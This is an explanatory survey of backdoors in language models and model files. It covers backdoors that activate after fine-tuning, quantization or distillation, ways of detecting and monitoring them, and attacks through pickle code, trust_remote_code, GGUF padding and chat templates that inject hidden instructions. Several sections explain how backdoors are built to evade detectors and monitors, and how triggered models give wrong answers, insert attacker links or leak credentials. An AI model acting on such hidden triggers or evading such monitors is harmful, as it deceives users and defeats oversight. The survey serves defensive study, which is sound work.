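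A model that starts answering harmful requests after fine-tuning has not necessarily been attacked. The normal Llama-3.2-3B, which nobody had tampered with, answered 4.4% of harmful requests before it was trained on code and 42.7% afterwards. The attacked 1B model's rate was not much higher, at 51.5% after training on general instructions.

Someone can also deliberately choose fine-tuning data that makes a model's answers more harmful. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), Guan, Hu and colleagues rated the harmfulness of answers to 330 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, scored 1.18 as released, 1.61 after fine-tuning on an entire harmless public dataset, and 1.21 after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from it. Fine-tuning on 100 examples that the researchers had picked for their unusually strong influence on the model raised the score to 3.71, although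 none of them contained anything harmful.

One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, where a refusal begins. Fine-tuning on harmless examples that change how answers start can then disrupt refusals.

The same symptom therefore has at least three possible causes: a backdoored model, a poisoned dataset, or ordinary training with no attacker involved. Fine-tuning a trusted model on the same data roughly separates the first cause from the other two. When the 3B model was trained on code, the attacked version ended 47.2 points above the normal one, a gap that the data alone can't explain. But a gap shows only that the starting model matters, because safety training may also hold up better in one base model than another when nobody has tampered with either.

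### Backdoors that appear only in the student

An attacker can also simulate distillation when planting a backdoor. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) built image classifiers that ignore a trigger, but student models distilled from them respond to it. While training the teacher, the attacker repeatedly distils a stand-in student from it and adjusts the teacher until the stand-in has the backdoor and the teacher still classifies triggered images correctly. The victim then distils a different student using only clean images.

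On a ten-class test, the backdoored teacher gave the attacker's answer for 1.5% of triggered pictures, while its students gave it for 77.3% to 99.9%, across three student designs and three distillation methods. On a 50-class test with larger pictures, the rates were 2.1% for the teacher and 53.0% to 92.0% for its students. The rate was zero for students of a clean teacher. The backdoored teacher's accuracy on the 50-class test was 64.3%, compared with 70.1% for a clean teacher.

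Part of the effect may come from the trigger rather than the teacher. The researchers optimised the trigger pattern to fool a clean teacher and its clean student. When they used a plain white patch instead, the attack's success rate in the students never exceeded 2.1%. The zero success rate in clean students is therefore a convincing control only if it was measured with the optimised pattern.

These experiments cover only image classifiers. Recent work on language models mostly concerns teachers whose backdoors are already active. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the probability the teacher gives each token. The trigger appeared in 2% of the prompts, and the data contained no harmful answers. The student inherited a backdoor that defeats its refusals. The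 backdoor's success rate was 89.2%, compared with 53.3% to 61.7% under three conventional methods. The student also complied with 15.8% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

A student can also learn a backdoor from the training examples alone. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tests this by training comparison models on the data without a teacher. The Llama and Gemma comparison models learned a backdoor whose trigger comes at the end of the prompt almost as well as the distilled students did. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in an instruction, but every student responded only when it was at the end, so the students had not copied the teacher's backdoor exactly.

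Fu and colleagues have better evidence that the teacher was the source. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger and gave the student the average of the teacher's probabilities for the two prompts. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. A developer needs such controls to trace a backdoor, but one who only wants to avoid shipping it should test the student, as Chen and colleagues advise, even if the teacher looks clean.

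### What a user can check

The most useful test is run on the fine-tuned model that people will use, and it has to cover more than the task the model was tuned for. A medical model can score well on medical questions and still advertise hamburgers or answer harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a user can run a first check early in fine-tuning.

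To judge the result, the user should fine-tune a trusted base on the same data with the same settings. If S is the rate of harmful answers from the suspect model and T the rate from the trusted one, the part that the data doesn't explain is

excess = (S_after − S_before) − (T_after − T_before)

For Llama-3.2-1B trained on mathematics, that gives (93.0 − 14.2) − (19.8 − 13.9) = 72.9 points. Confirming a small difference requires repeated runs because training results vary by chance. The comparison works best when the suspect model is a third party's variant of a well-known release, because the release can serve as the trusted base. If the suspect is the original developer's own model, there is no clean version to compare it with, and a model from another family gives a much rougher comparison.

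Quantizing a model or adding noise to its weights can reveal this backdoor before any fine-tuning, and takes less compute. Quantizing the attacked Llama-3.2-1B to four bits raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, and adding enough random noise to its weights raised the rate to 99.1%. Eight-bit quantization had no effect. Both checks rely on how this attack prepares a model for changes to its weights, so a clean result doesn't rule out an attack that works differently.

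Lee and colleagues offer a defence that works during fine-tuning. Because a dormant model has to behave safely when the attacker releases it, the user can record its safe responses to a set of harmful requests. The user also pairs each request with a harmless version. Before every training step, the software previews the step's effect. It applies a penalty if the recorded response would become less likely for the harmful request, or more likely for the harmless one, where a refusal would be a mistake. The defence cut harmful answers from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%, and harmful actions by agents from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%.

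These checks are weakest against an attack that needs both fine-tuning and a trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues built a model that, after fine-tuning, advertised in up to 68.1% of its answers when the prompt contained a certain keyword. Without the keyword the rate never passed 0.4%, so a user who didn't know the word would have seen a normal model before and after fine-tuning.

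## How well tests of weights and behaviour detect backdoors

A tester rarely knows whether a model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Researchers have developed five broad approaches to this problem, which differ in the kind of access to the model they require and the kind of result they produce.

| Approach | What the tester needs | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | A way to run the model, and suitable prompts | A rate of misbehaviour |
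| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and a measure of changed behaviour | A likely trigger to try out |
| Weight comparison | The weights and a trusted base, usually with other fine-tunes for calibration | A suspicion score, or part of the trigger |
| Activation inspection | The model's internal values as it runs | A score for each input |
| Run-time monitoring | Live requests or actions, and sometimes a trusted base | An alarm when something unusual happens |

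Researchers have tested most of these methods only on ordinary backdoors. Any method that relies on behaviour has to be run on the version people will use if merging or quantization activates the backdoor, as BEAT's results before and after merging showed. Methods that reconstruct a trigger phrase don't apply to backdoors that need none.

### Testing behaviour without the trigger

An ordinary accuracy test can miss a backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn Qwen2.5-1.5B into a filter for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. A clean adapter and a backdoored one both classified 95.7% of the test prompts correctly. When Lelle added the trigger to the 60 malicious prompts, the backdoored adapter labelled all of them harmless.

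Lelle's behavioural detector adds short phrases to malicious prompts and records how often each phrase gets the prompts through the filter. It treats a high average rate, or a single phrase that stands out from the rest, as a sign of a backdoor. Across 34 adapters, the detector separated poisoned from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases shared tokens with the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones. The same thresholds worked on a seven-billion-weight Qwen model and the one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, although the Llama test had only four adapters.

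These backdoors respond to particular tokens and not to a general kind of phrase, so the choice of test phrases matters. One backdoor, trained on a citation of a technical standard, worked 96% of the time with other citations from the same series but 17% of the time with similar citations from other series. A tester who tried only the other series might miss it. For a different trigger, one of the detector's two measures failed entirely.

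A filter with two possible answers is also unusually easy to test, because the tester knows which wrong answer an attacker would want. A general chatbot could misbehave in many ways, and the tester would need a measure for each.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Guessing triggers at random is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and 125 trillion three-token phrases. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by using the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor.

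Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has the model generate text from an almost empty prompt under 510 different settings. Some of the output repeats the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments that recur most often, places each one before a few ordinary questions, and calculates a score:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention that the fragment receives from the rest of the prompt. Attention determines how much one token influences the processing of another. H measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The other three symbols are weightings. A working trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model switches to a narrow set of outputs regardless of the question. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes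 the model's behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and in five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the false alarm rate remains very uncertain, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

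The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The paper says that the method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the search but less so of the final decision about whether a fragment changed the model's behaviour. The researchers made that decision using one measure for fixed sentences and a code-security checker for insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to choose measures without knowing which kind of harm to expect.

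Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Triggers that consist of a topic are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on such a backdoor. Only one of the 512 texts generated was related to the backdoor. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's and left out the rest of the scanner, so it shows only that a model may not readily leak this kind of trigger.

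Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the harmful action, tried to recover topic-based triggers from the model's internal workings. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking for traces in the weights

It is sometimes possible to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, starts from the difference between a suspect fine-tune and a trusted reference model:

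ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches a given layer of the trusted base model. The size of the change for that token is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where the average covers the matrices that receive the token at that layer. On its own, this measure is almost useless. Fine-tuning any copy of the same base tends to affect the same tokens, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score in clean fine-tunes:

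z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's scores among clean models. Suppose one token scores 5.0 against a clean average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. Another token scores only 2.0, but its clean average is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so its z is 6 and it is much more suspicious. In three cases where Khilar tried the method with and without this step, the method found the trigger in all three with the step and in none without it.

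Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 newly backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In every model, the highest-ranked word was part of the trigger. The training data also included decoy phrases that resembled the trigger but had no harmful effect, so the method wasn't just picking out any phrase that appeared often.

A related test for whether a model has any backdoor initially flagged two of six clean models. Both had been fine-tuned with smaller training steps than the models used for calibration. After Khilar corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that experiment.

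These models are small by current standards, with no more than half a billion weights each, and all of them learned the same artificial question-answering task. The 14 backdoors used only six different trigger phrases. More seriously, the method failed to identify the trigger in any of the eight models Khilar built to simulate an attacker who knows how it works. The backdoors in those models still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. Another kind of evasion defeated the method on all 16 models tested.

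The method detects a trace of the training rather than the backdoor itself. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still identified its trigger.

Adapters make weight comparison easier because an adapter file contains only the changes to the base model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) trains a classifier on adapters labelled as clean or backdoored. Its accuracy on Llama-2-7B adapters ranged from 98.33% to 100% across the reported attacks. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports no missed backdoors and no false alarms on unseen adapters for three model families.

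Lelle found that such scores can be fragile. A simple measure of how unevenly an adapter changes different parts of the model separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly for models with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 65% at seven billion. The adapter's random starting values affected the measure more than the poisoning did. Even at 1.5 billion weights, a threshold chosen for adapters of rank 16 (the width of the two thin grids in a LoRA) missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

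Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure, since PEFTGuard also worked on a seven-billion-weight model. Lelle relied on a few summary numbers, while PEFTGuard could learn from many labelled examples. But a defender using PEFTGuard's approach needs labelled examples for each base model. Khilar notes that one adapter detector was calibrated on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per base. Few users have such a collection, though a model hub could build one for the most popular bases.

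### Inspecting activations

A model's activations are the internal values it computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one request to the next, so they can reveal when a trigger takes effect.

The best-known result comes from a 2024 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes on the Sleeper Agents models. Linear probes measure how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. One way to choose the direction is to subtract the average activations for one kind of statement from those for its opposite. The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the probes still identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

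It is unclear how well such probes work on other backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built similar probes for a model with a backdoor planted through reinforcement learning. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that a probe may fail on a different model family or on a backdoor designed with that probe in mind.

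*LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria in Paris, used sparse autoencoders to study models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, by a measure that penalises both missed triggers and false alarms.

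The features that detected the trigger didn't always control the behaviour, so switching them off wouldn't necessarily disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the triggers and selected the features using prompts that contained them. Their result shows that the model represents the trigger in a recognisable way, but a tester without such prompts would find it much harder to identify the right features.

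### Monitoring a model in use

Zhong and Raghunathan need no triggered examples because they use weights to decide which activations to watch. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most, and their monitor uses 40 of these directions per layer. As the model handles ordinary requests, the monitor records the lowest and highest alignment between the model's activations and each direction. If a request produces an alignment outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor raises an alarm and widens that range.

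This design gives an upper limit on false alarms. If n ordinary requests arrive in random order, the chance that the newest sets a record high or low for one direction is 2/n. For t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 requests. The actual rate can fall below 1% sooner, because one request often sets records in several directions.

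Researchers tested the monitor on backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, using nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight, it flagged at least 93% of the conversations containing the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 66.7%, which the researchers attribute to the trigger's words being common in the ordinary conversations used for calibration. Detection improved when they changed the words. The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine, which doesn't cover this case. False alarm rates on ordinary conversations were between 0.2% and 0.7%, which is low for a research test, but at 0.5% a service with a million requests a day would have 5,000 false alarms a day.

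Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with BEAT on five models. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests at a 2% false alarm rate, while their monitor caught at least 98.7%. BEAT's developers had measured false alarms on 100 short, ordinary prompts. The new test used a more varied mix that included jailbreak attempts, which are hard to tell apart from triggered requests. A detector's false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on what its users normally send.

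A monitor for agents can check tool calls instead of activations, so it can stop a harmful action without identifying the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) applies this idea to a backdoor that makes an agent send out credentials when an ordinary setting has a certain value. This defence can't help with a backdoor that produces only bad advice.

### The need for a trusted base model

Khilar's method and Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor both require the weights of a trusted base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor without subtracting the base weights, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others. Adapter detectors work from the adapter file, but they need calibration for the base model it modifies.

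This requirement is easy to meet for a fine-tune of a well-known release. Subtracting the release's weights from the fine-tune's leaves only the changes made by whoever produced the fine-tune.

A new base model from an unknown publisher has no original to compare it with. Publishers rarely release the random weights that training started from, and the difference between those and the finished model would include everything the model had learned, of which a backdoor would be a tiny part.

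Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base, because any planted change that fine-tuning leaves intact cancels out. Weight comparison is therefore poorly suited to the backdoors described earlier that survive a user's fine-tuning, unless the tester has an older, clean version of the base. Microsoft's scanner needs only the suspect model's own files, so it is better suited to a new base, provided the trigger is a fixed phrase.

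### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. No efficient algorithm can find these backdoors, and although an exhaustive search might succeed in principle, it would take an impractical amount of time.

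Any classifier can be given a backdoor that is provably hard to detect by sending the model inputs and checking its outputs. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature, so a tester who can't read the weights would have to forge one to find an input on which the model differs from the clean version. The proof doesn't cover testers who can read the weights, because the signature check might be visible there.

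The other result holds even if the tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models. It covers networks that start with a layer of random features, which training leaves unchanged. The attacker tampers with the random choices, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from untampered random choices. Khilar's summary of the theory specifies two-layer networks with either random Fourier features or random ReLU units. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis, are hard to solve.

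Neither result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a modern language model from someone who has its weights. Later work has come somewhat closer. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to pretrained image models, including vision transformers, so that backdoors in them can't be detected from the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for a class of deep networks, in which even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail to detect the backdoor.

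All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that an attacker who has to train in a backdoor with poisoned data is much more constrained. As Khilar explains the argument, the model has to learn a rule for recognising the trigger from examples. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn, but if the model can learn it, someone with the weights can reconstruct it.

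This finding favours defenders in principle, but it doesn't give them a practical detector, and Khilar's own method failed against informed attackers. The finding also doesn't necessarily apply to the quantization attacks described earlier, in which the attacker controls individual weights as well as the training data.

A defender can also repair every model without first determining whether it contains a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and three colleagues, takes this approach. The 2022 theorems limit only detection, so they don't rule it out.

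### What contests show about unknown backdoors

Researchers who test a detector on backdoors they made themselves know what they are looking for. Contests are a better test because the organisers plant the backdoors and keep the details secret. The largest series is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Teams submitted detection programs, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models that the teams couldn't see. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) counts more than 16 challenges, which began with image classifiers and later included language models.

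*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger reconstruction took more computation and was arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

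Detectors often overfit to the round they were built for. Many still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but they were very sensitive to training choices such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A defender usually doesn't know these choices, which are made by the attacker.

Detectors that score perfectly on one set of backdoors can do much worse on less reliable ones. In a 2024 round on language models, the top submissions from four teams all separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, but the official test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUROC by less than five points. With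 only 12 models in the language-model test, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

Detectors also flagged some clean models. These models had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and the detectors mistook them for planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. An attacker can exploit one even though nobody planted it, so a flag on such a model may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of sabotage.

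Detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier than finding the trigger. In one edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a leading method recovered about 16% of the triggers, a rate comparable to sampling sentences at random, according to Khilar. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with backdoors in three DeepSeek-V3 models of 671 billion weights each. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the entrant zxsimon describes having the full weights and access to the activations, and lists automated trial prompts among the ideas that didn't quite work.

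Test sets also contain a much higher share of backdoored models than a model hub probably does. Microsoft tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. If only one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors with a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 88 models in a million and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. If the scanner also returns a likely trigger, someone can try it and dismiss most of the false alarms, which they can't do with only a suspicion score.

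### Backdoors in the wild

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, outside research and contests, of someone planting a backdoor in a model's weights to cause harm, whether an ordinary backdoor or one activated by a transformation such as quantization.

The known cases on public hubs are research models, demonstrations or a different kind of attack. Two of the backdoored models in Microsoft's study came from Hugging Face, but researchers had made them to study backdoors and both had "backdoor" in their names. Reese and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a model that the company Mithril Security altered to spread false information and uploaded as a demonstration in 2023. They also cite a 2024 report of about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, but those ran harmful code on the user's computer and did not rely on hidden behaviour in the weights.

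The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because few people look for them and the available detectors could easily miss one. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three popular models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million conversations. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for image generators, and reported no backdoors. But their audit could reveal a backdoor only if its trigger appeared in those conversations. A backdoor that activates after quantization or merging would be even harder to find in the published model.

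Finding a working trigger wouldn't prove that a model had been attacked, because some developers train a model to give a particular response to a secret phrase as a fingerprint that helps them prove ownership. To confirm an attack, investigators would also need to show that the hidden behaviour was harmful and that somebody had put it there on purpose.

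## Model files that carry code or hidden instructions

The attacks described so far put harmful behaviour in a model's weights. The malicious uploads that researchers have found on public hubs instead used other parts of the download: the weights' file format, the accompanying Python files and the chat template.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

While a program is using a model, it holds the model in memory as many connected objects, such as lists, settings and large grids of numbers. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. According to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Python follows these instructions one at a time and keeps its unfinished objects on a stack, a pile in which the newest item is on top. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top item, which should be the finished model.

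Most of the instructions are harmless steps such as creating an empty list or adding a number to it. Three kinds can do more. An import fetches a function or other object from the Python software on the user's computer, an invocation runs it with values taken from the file, and an alteration changes an object that already exists. Ordinary models need these too, for example to call the PyTorch function that turns raw bytes into a grid of weights. But pickle itself doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so whoever writes the file can choose Python functions that delete files, open network connections or start other programs.

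Python runs each instruction in the file as soon as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is valid. The security company ReversingLabs demonstrated this with a deliberately damaged file. Loading ended in an error, but an instruction near the beginning had already written a new file to the disk. Malicious code can therefore run even when a model fails to load.

### How much of the hub still uses pickle

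Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle in 929 of them (9.3%), across 9,544 files. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The 9.3% figure covers new and popular repositories, and pickle is more common among older ones. *PickleBall* (2025) studied repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found that 21% of the models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. The 9.3% also counts repositories that offer a safer format alongside pickle, which the 21% excludes, so the real difference between new models and older ones is larger than the gap between the two figures.

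Pickle's share of models has fallen, but downloads of repositories with pickle files have risen. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites one estimate that 80% of open models used pickle in 2023, and another study's finding that monthly downloads of these repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. These counts overstate how often people load pickle, because publishers often keep the old pickle file after adding a safer copy, and people may download only the safer one.

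People use risky model files despite public warnings. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for code that mentions any of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models, about 22%, in at least one open-source project. One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 projects. A flag isn't proof of malware, so these projects aren't necessarily infected. The researchers also found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they analysed, that developers verified where a model came from.

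### What safetensors does and doesn't protect

Safetensors removes the instructions altogether, so nothing in the format makes the loader call a function. The file begins with the length of its header. The header is a plain-text table that lists each tensor, or grid of numbers, with its name, dimensions, number type and the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the data. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of 16-bit weights, the header would point to a stretch of 33,554,432 bytes, which the loader would copy into memory as numbers.

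Safetensors prevents the attack that pickle allows but doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. The repository may also contain Python files that the model needs, a separate chat template file or an old pickle copy of the weights. A label saying that a model uses safetensors describes only the safetensors file.

### Repositories that ask to run their own code

Some models can't run without extra Python code. A library such as Hugging Face's Transformers already contains code for common model designs, so a repository for one of those models only has to supply settings and weights. When a developer invents a new way of tracking word order, for example, the library doesn't yet have the code to use the weights, so the developer includes it in the repository. The DeepSeek-R1 repository came with such Python files.

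Users have to explicitly allow a model repository's custom code to run, which they do in Transformers through a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, explain that the library then downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the user's access to the computer. They collected about 45,000 repositories with custom code from five model-sharing platforms. Nearly all users who turn the setting on probably just want the model to work, and they would have the same reason to turn it on for a malicious copy of a legitimate model.

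The permission also covers code added to the repository later. If an attacker takes over a trusted developer's account and replaces the Python files, users who load the latest version will run the replacement. Users can avoid this by loading a specific version, identified by its commit hash, but they still have to judge whether that version is safe.

Refusing to let a model run code is a sensible default, but it has failed at least once. In June 2026, researchers at the company Pluto disclosed a flaw in the Transformers library that let a malicious model run code even when the user had disallowed it, according to Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*.

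A few other formats fall between pure data and custom code. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a "Lambda" layer that stores Python code inside the model. Recent versions will not load one from a file unless the user turns off a safety setting. ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, describes the model's whole calculation as a graph of operations. Most operations are standard, but a graph can include custom ones that the user has to install as separate software.

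When a model file stores the calculation, an attacker can also put a backdoor there. Nguyen and colleagues describe architectural backdoors, in which the attacker adds a hidden path that changes the output when a trigger appears. Retraining the weights may not remove this path. Safetensors and GGUF files offer less room for such backdoors, because the program that runs the model normally supplies the calculation.

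### A GGUF file from beginning to end

A GGUF file starts with a short header that identifies the format and gives the number of metadata entries and tensors. The metadata follows as a list of names and values, which covers the kind of model, the vocabulary, settings and usually the chat template. The tensor table then gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number format and position. The weights fill the rest of the file, after a little padding that aligns their starting position.

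Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the byte ranges that the table points to, as Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains. If D is the position where the weights begin, oᵢ is where tensor i starts relative to D, and sᵢ is its size, then the model's data ends at

E = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ)

where the maximum is taken over all the tensors. Suppose the weights begin at byte 1,000 and the last tensor starts 8,000 bytes later and is 2,000 bytes long. The data then ends at byte 11,000. If the file is 12,500 bytes long, the program never reads the last 1,500 bytes. They could contain anything, including a complete Windows program, without changing how the model loads or what it writes.

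The safetensors loader rejects a file if its tensors don't fill the data section exactly. GGUF programs stop reading after the last tensor and ignore any extra bytes. Those bytes can't do anything unless a program extracts and runs them.

### How a template adds text that the user never sees

A language model has no built-in structure for conversations. It processes one continuous text, which the chat template assembles. If a user types "Suggest a hotel in Lisbon", the template adds markers showing who is speaking, puts any standing instructions at the top, and marks where the model's reply should begin. The chat window shows only the user's sentence and the reply.

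Templates are small programs, usually written in a language called Jinja2, because formatting a model's input can be complicated. For example, a model that calls tools needs their descriptions in a particular layout, but only when tools are available. An attacker can use the same conditional logic to create a backdoor without changing the weights. The altered template adds a line to the standing instructions, such as an order to recommend one hotel chain, only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The model cannot distinguish that line from an instruction written by the company running the chatbot.

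Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, state the property that makes this hard to notice. If T is the original template, T′ the altered one and m a conversation without the trigger, then

T′(m) = T(m)

When the trigger is absent, a well-made backdoored template gives the model exactly the same text as a clean one. It therefore doesn't lower benchmark scores or change ordinary answers, as many of the backdoored weights in earlier sections did. A test of the model's behaviour can find the backdoor only if it includes the trigger.

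A template is far easier to inspect than billions of weights because it is text. A user can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it with the template that the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, since many organisations change their templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. That is less of a problem for someone checking a single file, who may have only a few changed lines to read. Checking may still be possible for a hub, because many files share the same template. In April 2026, Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but they contained only 3,130 different templates.

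Programs such as llama.cpp run a GGUF file's template in a restricted engine that has no access to the operating system, so *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) exaggerates the direct danger to the computer when it compares GGUF to the .exe files that hold Windows programs. llama-cpp-python, a popular way of using llama.cpp from Python, lacked this restriction until its developers fixed a flaw, disclosed in 2024, that allowed templates to run code. The fix doesn't prevent hidden instructions, which need only the features that every template uses.

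### What the experiments found

Fogel works for Pillar Security, an Israeli company that first reported the problem in 2025. The later study, with researchers from Fujitsu, measured it on 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In the first experiment, the altered template contained an instruction to give believable but wrong answers whenever a polite, ordinary-sounding phrase appeared in the question. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the two most important conditions.

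| Model family | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 89.4 | 9.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 75.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen | 91.4 | 25.3 |
| Mistral | 85.7 | 16.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| Gemma | 92.7 | 7.1 |
| Phi | 88.6 | 19.5 |
| Average | 89.6 | 14.8 |

Accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points when only the phrase or only the altered template was present. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, instead of the priesthood.

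A second experiment used the template to make models include a web address chosen by the attacker. They did so in 90% of triggered answers when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a web page wouldn't display, and 67% when it was encoded. The address never appeared without the trigger. The paper's summary reports success rates above 80%, which fits the first two versions but not the third.

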